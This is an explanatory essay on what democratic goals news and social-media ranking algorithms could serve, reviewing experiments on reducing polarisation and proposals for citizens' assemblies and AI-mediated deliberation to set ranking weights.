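Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and each of them loses 2 points by reading about the council budget, because it is dull. Every informed reader makes the council slightly more careful, which is worth 0.01 points to each resident. A resident would lose 2 points by reading and gain only 0.01 from her own effort, so everyone watches football instead. But if all 1,000 read about the budget, each would gain 10 points and lose 2. A feed that shows every resident exactly what she would choose therefore leaves each of them 8 points worse off than one that gets them all to read about the budget.

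The residents might well vote for the duller feed if they were choosing for the whole town instead of for themselves. The social goal would then still rest on their preferences about a shared system. A more demanding view is that a democracy needs informed citizens even if most of them would vote for a football feed. Anyone who holds this view has to say what democracy requires of people, and political theorists disagree about that.

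### Four theories of democracy, four feeds

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, works out what different theories of democracy imply for the software that selects news. She discusses three theories in detail and a fourth, the critical theory, more briefly.

| Theory | What it expects of citizens | What the recommender would rank up |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | to vote, and otherwise to live as they like | whatever interests the reader, plus the main political issues near elections |
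| Participatory | to take an active part in public life | political news and background, with the main viewpoints in proportion |
| Deliberative | to weigh views that conflict with their own | balanced articles and views new to this reader, with equal space for different groups |
| Critical | to notice who is left out | minority and marginalised voices, including provocative ones |

Suppose 60% of a country supports a cap on rents, 30% opposes it, and 10% wants the state to build homes instead. A participatory recommender with ten places for articles on the subject might divide them six, three and one. A deliberative one would give each view three or four places and make sure each reader saw the views that were new to them. A critical one might give most places to the 10%, especially if many of them were homeless people whom newspapers rarely quote. A liberal one would let a football fan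 read about football until a vote on the cap was near. Some liberal theorists compare good news coverage to a burglar alarm, which only needs to get people's attention when something is wrong.

The theories also disagree about what counts as a failure. A deliberative theorist thinks a reader who sees only articles she agrees with is in a harmful filter bubble. A liberal may not mind if a reader sees only articles about pensions, because that reader may become an expert others can rely on. A critical theorist may welcome a feed in which members of a marginalised group mostly meet one another, since this can give them the confidence to speak in public. Measuring how narrow people's feeds are therefore can't show by itself whether the feeds harm democracy. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for a democratic recommender.

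Theorists also disagree about tone. Deliberative theorists favour calm and impartial writing, while critical theorists suspect that rules of civility silence people with good reason to be angry. Sax (2022) objects in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* that people debating news recommenders rely too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and ignore *agonism*, a family of theories according to which open political conflict is valuable.

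*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) builds on these theories to develop ways of assessing how diverse a newsroom's recommendations are. A newspaper can pick one of the theories and tell its readers which. Choosing one is harder for a platform with a billion users, because every theory has supporters among them.

### How the BBC works from its mission

The BBC starts with goals set by its Royal Charter, which requires it to act in the public interest and to serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains. The charter also lists public purposes, such as supporting learning and reflecting the United Kingdom's different communities, but none of these goals is a quantity that software can maximise.

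As of 2023, the BBC had editors judge its recommenders' output before release. Data scientists first looked for algorithms that predicted users' choices well and drew on a wide range of the catalogue. Editors then compiled a list of difficult items, such as political, legal or distressing stories, to test a prototype. They scored and commented on its recommendations. The data scientists adjusted the algorithm and added rules to filter out unsuitable content, and they repeated the process with the editors until the scores reached a threshold. The BBC released the system only after its scores had stayed above the threshold for a set number of weeks.

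Once a recommender was live, though, the BBC still measured its success by how often people clicked. The charter had put limits on a system that pursued clicks but had not given it a new target. BBC staff called this approach naive and were looking for better measures. They also had an advantage over social media companies, because the BBC makes or commissions everything it recommends, so editors have already checked each item.

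The duty to serve everyone also raises a problem that can't be seen in any one user's feed. Suppose programmes about Wales make up a tenth of all recommendations. This could mean that a tenth of listeners are recommended nothing else, or that every listener gets one such programme in ten. The rest of the country learns something about Wales only in the second case. A broadcaster that wants to create shared experiences therefore has to count how many people each kind of programme reaches, as well as how often the system recommends it.

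### Can a feed reduce hostility?

Researchers have tested several social goals on real feeds. Most of the tests concern *affective polarisation*, which means disliking the other party and its supporters more than one's own. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed turning measures that social scientists already use, such as scales of anti-democratic attitudes, directly into ranking targets.

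*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment on X. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study using a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving flagged posts down some people's feeds and adding flagged posts to other people's. Each group had its own control group.

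People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The two effects were similar in size even though one group saw 91% fewer flagged posts and the other only 23% more. People who saw fewer flagged posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference in emotions. Their engagement didn't change measurably.

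The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, covered the 2024 presidential election and its aftermath. The organisers chose two of the five rankers themselves and three through a competition. They left the feeds of a 2,729-person control group unchanged. They surveyed participants at sign-up, just before the election and just before the inauguration. Their index of affective polarisation combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it. The table shows each ranker's effect in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

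| Ranker | What it changes | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as reasoning, respect and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | does the same, and moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | swaps political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
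| Diverse Approval | swaps political posts for ones that both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | adds posts from 95 news sources with high reliability ratings | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Taken together, the rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. Two of them, Add News and the ranker that also moved toxic posts down, had significant effects individually. The other rankers' estimated effects were also reductions, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranker is better than another. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging in the earlier sense of approval from both sides, had the smallest estimated effect.

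Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point result with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but Piccardi measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points are a fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other. The estimates suggest that the gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The 1.5-point fall is also not statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, although the result for the full index is.

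Changing the goal didn't always reduce the time people spent on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. The rise on X is about a tenth, because participants averaged only about three minutes a day there on the computers in the study. Diverse Approval was the exception, reducing time on X by half a minute. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed, but the increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't the best available even for keeping people there.

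The earlier Facebook and Instagram experiments with chronological feeds were among the studies that researchers ran with Meta around the 2020 election. Others reduced reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, and none of these changes affected polarisation either. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that the Meta studies tested the wrong changes, because showing people more from the other side differs from showing them its more constructive posts. The platform may matter too. Among people who hadn't used X at all before the Challenge changed their feeds, the estimated effect was 0.015 SD and could easily be due to chance, although leaving out only the heavier X users made no difference.

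### Can a feed make people better informed?

Add News was meant to teach people about current events. Up to 15% of the posts in its users' feeds came from the selected news sources, yet their scores on a news quiz didn't improve. The quiz was a crude measure, since it only asked people to pick out the false headlines from five recent ones. Across all five rankers, people who weren't Democrats did 0.15 SD worse on it than similar people in the control group, while Democrats did about the same. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance, but a platform that hopes to inform the whole public should check whether it holds up.

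Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, studied beliefs more directly, with a miniature platform in place of a real one. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes the design. Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another thousand stated their beliefs on the topics, saw feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts:

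- at random;
- by total engagement;
- by approval from the reader's own political side, which they call personalised engagement;
- by approval from both sides, which is bridging;
- by how much a post should improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs, which they call intelligence-based ranking.

Personalised engagement left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, although they rated its posts favourably and found them insightful. This is good evidence that people can like a feed that misinforms them, and that asking them whether they like it won't reveal the problem. However, this ranking counted only approval by the user's own side as engagement, whereas real platforms use a mix of clicks, replies and watch time.

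Burton and colleagues found only partial support for the hypotheses that bridging increases consensus and that intelligence-based ranking improves accuracy. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that the effects varied by topic and that neither method was better on every topic. Intelligence-based ranking worked best on topics with a correct answer. A platform could use this ranking for forecasts that it can later check, but it couldn't determine which posts make beliefs about religion more accurate.

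### Can a feed show people what others are really like?

A person who mostly sees furious posts may conclude that most people are furious. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,000 active American Bluesky users, both Democrats and Republicans, over eight weeks around the 2024 election. They built one feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement, one that was chronological, and one that limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

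Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media*. People with the engagement feed also became worse at judging what other users consider normal. People with a redesigned feed saw less contentious content and enjoyed the platform about as much or slightly more.

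Brady told MediaCat's *Study* that the team was making no moral claims about what people post and only wanted feeds to be more representative. That goal is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are good. But the redesigned feed also demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive dialogue, so it relied on some judgments about how people should talk.

These goals can conflict with accuracy. In four earlier experiments with 7,295 people, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that an engagement feed made people overestimate how often others post moralised, emotional content that favours their own side. A bridging feed showed less of this content, but it led people to underestimate how common some of it is. A calmer feed can therefore also give a false picture. For example, someone who never sees how angry tenants are about their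 rents may be surprised by an election result.

### How much does a small effect justify?

An effect of 0.027 SD is very small. If we picked one person at random from the Challenge's changed feeds and one from its control group, the person with the changed feed would be less polarised about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average gap in warmth between the parties was about 40 points, and it fell by only 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so this fall reverses about two and a half years of growth, or one-sixteenth of the growth over that period.

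A small shift in the average can matter more at the extremes. If polarisation scores follow a bell curve, about 23,000 people in every million are more than two standard deviations above the average. Lowering everyone's score by 0.027 standard deviations would bring about 1,400 of them below that line. This estimate assumes that the most hostile people change as much as everyone else. The experiment also found no change in support for political violence or in empathy for the other side, and researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party leads to violence or undemocratic behaviour.

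The effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. The browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised people also share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts did better. These are reasonable guesses, but writers who learn that personal stories rank well could also attach one to an attack.

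A platform therefore has reason to try such a ranking if users lose little by it, and to keep measuring what happens. The change can last as long as the platform keeps it in the software, whereas the effects of one-off exercises that reduce polarisation by more tend to wear off. The results are too weak to justify a law forcing every feed to use one of these rankings, or taking the old ranking away from users who prefer it. They also do not show that feeds caused most of the polarisation, since a change in ranking can reduce polarisation that has other causes.

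### Who may choose the goal?

Social goals can be paternalistic. This objection applies most clearly to Add News, whose users reported worse experiences and did no better on the quiz. Part of their dissatisfaction may come from the news itself, because the survey asked whether people had seen anything they considered bad for the world. The objection is weaker when the goal is to protect people other than the user. A platform that demotes posts stirring up contempt for immigrants may be doing so to protect immigrants, whether or not it also benefits the reader.

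Platforms can also make such changes without many users noticing. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants said that the extension hadn't affected their experience of X. This suggests that the change didn't bother most of them, but people can't object to something they haven't noticed. The participants had agreed to take part in a study. Ordinary users would not have, so the platform would need to tell them about the goal and let them turn it off.

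A more serious danger is that a party or an owner takes control of the definitions. The eight attitudes in Piccardi's study include support for undemocratic candidates and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Researchers can define these carefully, but a government with the same tool could call its opponents undemocratic and hide their posts. China's rules on "positive energy" already let the state decide what counts as uplifting. Even with honest definitions, if one party's politicians attack elections more often, a fair classifier will demote more of that party's posts, and its supporters will call it biased. Piccardi and colleagues found that the effect on readers didn't differ significantly by party, but the software could still have demoted one party's posts more often.

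The scoring rule for the Challenge's toxicity ranker shows how a definition can favour one theory of democracy. Leaving out some details of the weights, it is

score = average of six good qualities − ½ × average manipulation − ½ × average toxicity

where "manipulation" includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. Suppose two posts about the police both average 0.4 on the good qualities. One is a polite question about training, which loses nothing and scores 0.4. The other is by a mother whose son died in custody. If her anger earns the post 0.2 for manipulation and 0.1 for toxicity, it scores 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25 and appears lower. A deliberative theorist might accept that result, but a critical theorist would say that the feed has hidden the person whom others most needed to hear. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, but a penalty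 on outrage can't tell a grieving mother from a professional agitator.

Defenders of social goals reply that engagement ranking also imposes a goal users didn't ask for, and experimental evidence now shows that its effects aren't neutral. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The Twitter audit had already found that users didn't prefer the political tweets the engagement algorithm chose for them. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

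This reply shows that engagement deserves no special protection as the default goal, but it doesn't give any other goal a mandate. The BBC's editors can cite a public charter when they turn down a popular recommendation, and the public can use the same charter to criticise them. Engineers at a private platform who decide to reduce hostility can cite only their own view that it is worth doing. X's users never chose how much a reply should count, and they would have no more say over a penalty for moral outrage unless someone asked them.

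## Should people deliberate before their judgments are counted?

If X asked its users how heavily its feed should penalise moral outrage, most would answer within seconds, and few would know which posts the penalty affects. Supporters of *deliberative democracy* think people should exchange reasons before they decide something together, so that a vote reflects the opinions they hold after hearing one another.

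### What discussion could add to a vote

A vote by itself records opinions as they are. Suppose 60 of 100 users want a heavy penalty on outrage and 40 want none. When they talk, one supporter says she is tired of professional agitators. An opponent points out that the penalty would also push down a post by a mother whose son died in custody. Some supporters hadn't realised this and change their minds. The group also discovers that most people on both sides would accept a penalty limited to accounts that post outrage many times a day, which wasn't on the ballot. That proposal passes by 75 to 25. The 25 still lose, but they have heard the others' reasons and had a chance to answer them, which may make the result easier to accept.

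The example combines two arguments. The epistemic argument is that deliberation leads to better decisions because people pool what they know. The legitimacy argument is that people have reason to accept a decision they had a fair chance to influence, even if they think it is wrong. The political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List, whom Hafid and colleagues quote, hold that a collective decision is legitimate to the extent that the people it affects can take part in the deliberation. A well-informed panel that met in secret might choose excellent ranking weights, but its decision would have no legitimacy in this sense. An open and fair assembly might still choose weights that spread medical falsehoods.

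Discussion can also make a group less accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem relies on voters making independent mistakes, and one confident speaker can lead a whole group to make the same mistake. A platform could therefore collect people's answers to factual questions before they talk, and use the discussion mainly to decide what the ranking should achieve.

### A mini-public on ranking

Millions of users can't hold a conversation, so most proposals rely on a *mini-public*, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which deliberates and then makes recommendations. Ireland used one on abortion, and South Korea used one on nuclear power. Aviv Ovadya, who also proposed bridging-based ranking, wants platforms to do the same, an idea he calls *platform democracy*. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, he works through an example about political advertisements on Facebook. For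 a question about ranking, the process would run as follows:

1. **Commitment.** The company gives an independent organiser a fixed sum and a question, such as how the feed should treat outrage in political posts. It promises to carry out any proposal that more than 70% of members support, or at least to explain publicly why it rejects one that more than 50% support.
2. **Lottery.** The organiser invites all users in the country, and perhaps non-users whom the decision affects, and draws about 100 members from those who volunteer. Members receive pay and help with costs such as childcare.
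3. **Learning.** Over one to three weekends, members hear from engineers, researchers, campaigners and politicians, and can ask for other witnesses.
4. **Deliberation.** For at least one more weekend, they discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and write and amend proposals.
5. **Decision.** They vote on each proposal, and the company does what it promised.

The lottery needs adjusting because volunteers differ from users as a whole. Bailey Flanigan, who designs selection algorithms for assemblies, argues in a talk described in a16z crypto's *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition* that a plain draw would reproduce the bias in who volunteers. Suppose 40% of users have a degree, but 800 of the 1,000 volunteers do. A plain draw of 100 would seat about 80 graduates. If the organiser instead draws 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates, the panel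 has the same share of graduates as the users. Each graduate who volunteers then has a 5% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate 30%. Quotas, like reweighting raters, correct only for traits that have been recorded.

### From a recommendation to ranking weights

The process is weakest after the vote, when engineers have to turn sentences into software. Suppose 80 of the 100 members agree that the feed should favour constructive political posts, even if people engage with them somewhat less. The engineers build a model that scores how constructive each post is, and add that score to predicted engagement:

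score = engagement + *w* × constructiveness

Post A has an engagement of 0.8 and a constructiveness of 0.2, and post B has 0.5 and 0.6. If *w* is 0.5, A outscores B by 0.9 to 0.8. If *w* is 1, B outscores A by 1.1 to 1.0. Both weights favour constructive posts more than before, so the company could choose 0.5 and say it had followed the recommendation.

The members could narrow this gap by ranking examples as well as writing principles. If most of them put B above A, *w* has to be more than 0.75. If most would still put a post with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 above one with 0.3 and 0.5, *w* has to be less than 1.5. But no choice of *w* helps if the model's scores for constructiveness are wrong, for instance if it gives the grieving mother's post a score near zero. So the members would also have to check the model's scores, and meet again after a trial to look at the new feed.

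### What Meta has tried

Meta has come closest to holding an assembly on ranking. In early 2022 Meta and the consultancy BIT ran three online assemblies with 257 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. They discussed climate posts that may mislead people without containing a claim that fact-checkers could disprove. According to BIT, participants heard from experts and then voted on four options: informing users (for example with labels), reducing the posts' spread, banning the posts or doing nothing. All three assemblies preferred informing users. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would lead to less discussion of the subject.

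The participants had spent days on this judgment about ranking, but they lacked some of the evidence they needed. BIT acknowledges that it hadn't told them how well each option was likely to work, and that some had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reported that Meta at first refused to say what the groups had decided. Meta (2022) said in November that the results had "helped inform" its approach to climate content. The measures it described to BIT include a tool for finding trusted climate information and work with researchers on explaining common myths. These fit the vote, but none changes how Facebook ranks posts, and Meta might have taken them anyway.

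That December, Meta and Stanford University held a much larger "Community Forum" on bullying in virtual reality. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals, in 23 languages. Software ran the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members and stepping in when people were uncivil. Participants answered the same questions before and after the discussions. These results concern private spaces in which bullying or harassment happens repeatedly, except the first, which concerns private spaces in general:

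| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to recorded video | 59% | 71% |
| Make creators take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the spaces less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
| Stop their creators from making more private spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the spaces | 39% | 43% |

The share of knowledge questions that participants answered correctly also rose by about ten percentage points afterwards, which gives some support to the epistemic case. Most people supported making a space less visible because of harassment, which is much like downranking it, but the climate assemblies opposed downranking misleading posts. An assembly's decision about one kind of content may therefore be a poor guide to decisions about another.

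Meta says this forum directly influenced its decision to add "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. Its later forums haven't dealt with feeds. The 2023 and 2024 forums covered generative AI and had 1,545 and 887 participants. In November 2025, one forum covered AI agents, with 503 people and other companies taking part, and another covered AI wearables such as smart glasses.

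### Letting people build the algorithm

The other well-known experiments concern different technologies, so they apply to recommenders only by analogy. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that need it. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but may leave poorer areas with less.

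Over a year, about two dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part. Each built a computer model that ranks the possible recipients as its maker would. When a donation arrives, the software combines the models' rankings by Borda count, a voting method. On past data, the software shared food more equitably than human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair.

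A recommender could copy this by having a model of each assembly member vote on posts. Engineers wouldn't have to guess what weight a written recommendation implied, but they would still have to choose the voting rule. The experiment is weaker evidence about deliberation, because people built their models individually. Lee and colleagues found that the way people build their models may affect the views they express. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines how algorithms assign students to schools, warns that relying on individual preferences can hold back social justice, and calls for more expressive ways to take part. Someone who ranks food banks can't use the ranking to say that the city needs more of them.

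### A constitution for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation in which 1,002 Americans helped write rules for a chatbot. The AI company Anthropic, which trains its models to follow a written list of principles it calls a constitution, ran the consultation on Polis with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they judged unsuitable, which left 275.

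They scored each statement by multiplying the share of people who agreed with it in one opinion group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. One with 86% in both scores 0.74 and is included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But, as with bridging, a minority scattered across both groups can still be outvoted.

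There was no obvious cut-off, so the researchers chose the one that gave the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. The model they trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Engineers who add an assembly's wishes to a feed would have the same difficulty telling whether the feed follows them. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, so the process was closer to an open survey than to an assembly.

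### AI as a mediator

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models to help a small group find a statement its members can support. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each person writes an opinion on a question. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose a draft, the members criticise it, and the process repeats. In the experiments, people preferred the resulting statements to ones written by human mediators, and groups often ended up less divided. The questions were about public policy, but a platform could use the same method to draft a rule about ranking.

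*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method used with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. From April to July 2024, Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people then took part in a joint one. They wrote statements and voted on one another's, and a bridging algorithm picked those that all sides tended to support. A language model rewrote these as a shorter list. People from every side reviewed the list, and then all participants voted again.

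At least 84% of each group agreed with each of the ten final statements the organisers published. An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages had at least 92% support in each group and came first among five demands to world leaders.

Some of the common ground came from talking. Israeli Jewish participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October was unacceptable. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers went through the results, some worried that this would rule out discussing why the attack had happened. The group agreed to distinguish "justifying" the attack, which means calling it morally right, from "explaining" it, which means saying what caused it. Voting on the original wording could have measured the disagreement but couldn't have produced this distinction.

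Konya and colleagues point out that the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the results don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. The study also had no comparison group. Methods designed to find agreement tend to favour bland statements, as bridging may do in a feed.

A mediating model can also influence the result by leaving things out. Hafid and colleagues cite research showing that language models' summaries of deliberations under-represent minority views. The peacebuilders' final vote, which involved no AI, guards well against a misleading statement because people can reject it, but it can't restore a proposal the model dropped earlier. A platform that used such a tool should therefore publish the original statements next to the summary and let members put a missing one back on the ballot.

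### Recent assemblies on platforms and media

Several assemblies in 2025 and 2026 discussed platform rules, but they mostly advised governments. A citizens' forum in the German state of Baden-Württemberg met between June and October 2025 and made 44 recommendations, including a social media ban for children up to the age of ten (Mehr Demokratie's *Making media fit for the future*). In Canada, a youth assembly on AI and online harms met in person with 100 members and reported in April 2026 (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations*). MeDeMAP's *Deliverable 6.4* (2026) collects resolutions on media and democracy from citizens' parliaments, including one in the Czech Republic. No large platform seems to have let an assembly set its feed's ranking weights.

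### Who sets the question, and who pays?

Whoever chooses the question can control much of the answer. Meta picks the topics of its forums, and it offered the climate assemblies their four options. Its *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) calls the recommendations non-binding. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and likewise found that most projects asked people about particular settings and left the main design decisions to others. A company could hold a fair assembly on how much to penalise outrage without ever asking whether the feed should maximise engagement.

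In Ovadya's example too, Facebook chooses the issue. He suggests an independent body like Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, could choose questions for assemblies. Assembly members can change and add proposals in his version, which gives them more power than voting on a company's list would.

For large companies, the time an assembly takes is a bigger problem than its cost. Paying a hundred members $150 a day for two weekends would cost $60,000, plus organisers, experts and travel. Ovadya thinks the whole process could take less than three months, but DemocracyNext's practical guide, *Before the assembly*, allows at least two months for the commitment and design and up to two more for the lottery. Companies change their rankings far more often than every few months. An assembly could set goals and limits once a year and let engineers adjust the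 weights within them.

### Does discussion make people more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned of *group polarisation*, in which people who lean one way before a discussion lean further that way afterwards. This happens because they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and because they want the others to think well of them. In a 2005 experiment, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss issues such as climate change in separate groups. The liberals generally became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

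Unlike those groups, mini-publics mix people with different views and give them balanced evidence and a facilitator. Ovadya cites a 2019 *Science* article in which Dryzek and others argue that well-organised deliberation can overcome polarisation even among like-minded people. In the virtual-reality forum, support rose for every measure in the table, including two that fewer than half of participants had supported at the start, so the groups weren't simply exaggerating what most members already thought. But a weekend of talking about harassment may make any measure against it look more attractive. Organisers can test for this by giving some groups the same evidence without the discussion.

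### When people still disagree

Discussion often leaves people divided. In the climate assemblies, some Americans strongly opposed a ban, others strongly opposed doing nothing, and they agreed only on milder measures. Pressing them for consensus could silence the minority, so an assembly still needs a voting rule.

Ovadya's 70% threshold protects minorities, but it also favours the company. If 65 of 100 members want a lower weight on replies, the company only has to explain why it is keeping the weight it chose. For a single weight, a better option would be for the company to promise to adopt the middle member's favourite. If members' preferences fit a single scale, as in Black's result, that weight would beat any other in a majority vote.

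### A few hundred people for billions

A small panel can estimate what a very large population would think. A random sample of 100 usually measures the share of people with a given view to within about ten percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about three, whether the platform has a million users or three billion. But a small panel can easily miss small groups. If 1% of users belong to a religious minority, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. With 500 people, the chance is below 1%. Ovadya would start with a single country and language, where a panel can cover more of the relevant differences, and move to global assemblies later.

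Sampling supports the epistemic case for deliberation better than the legitimacy case. The panel's members have heard the evidence and may have changed their minds, while everyone else only sees their feed change. On Dryzek and List's view, legitimacy depends on the people affected being able to deliberate, and a panel leaves nearly all of them out. In the virtual-reality forum, 82% of participants said they would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions, but this doesn't show whether people who didn't take part would agree.

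Ovadya replies that most people could recognise someone like themselves on the panel, and that broadcasting the hearings would let them follow the arguments. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia likewise notes in Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that people seem to accept decisions more readily when people like themselves make them. The alternatives have problems too. When Facebook let all its users vote on its rules in 2009, hardly anyone did. Company engineers who set the weights represent the public less well than a panel drawn by lot.

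Before changing the feed, a platform could also test whether the panel's reasons persuade anyone else. It could show several thousand randomly chosen users the recommendation and the best arguments on both sides. If most of them still rejected the recommendation, the platform would have good reason to send it back to the panel.
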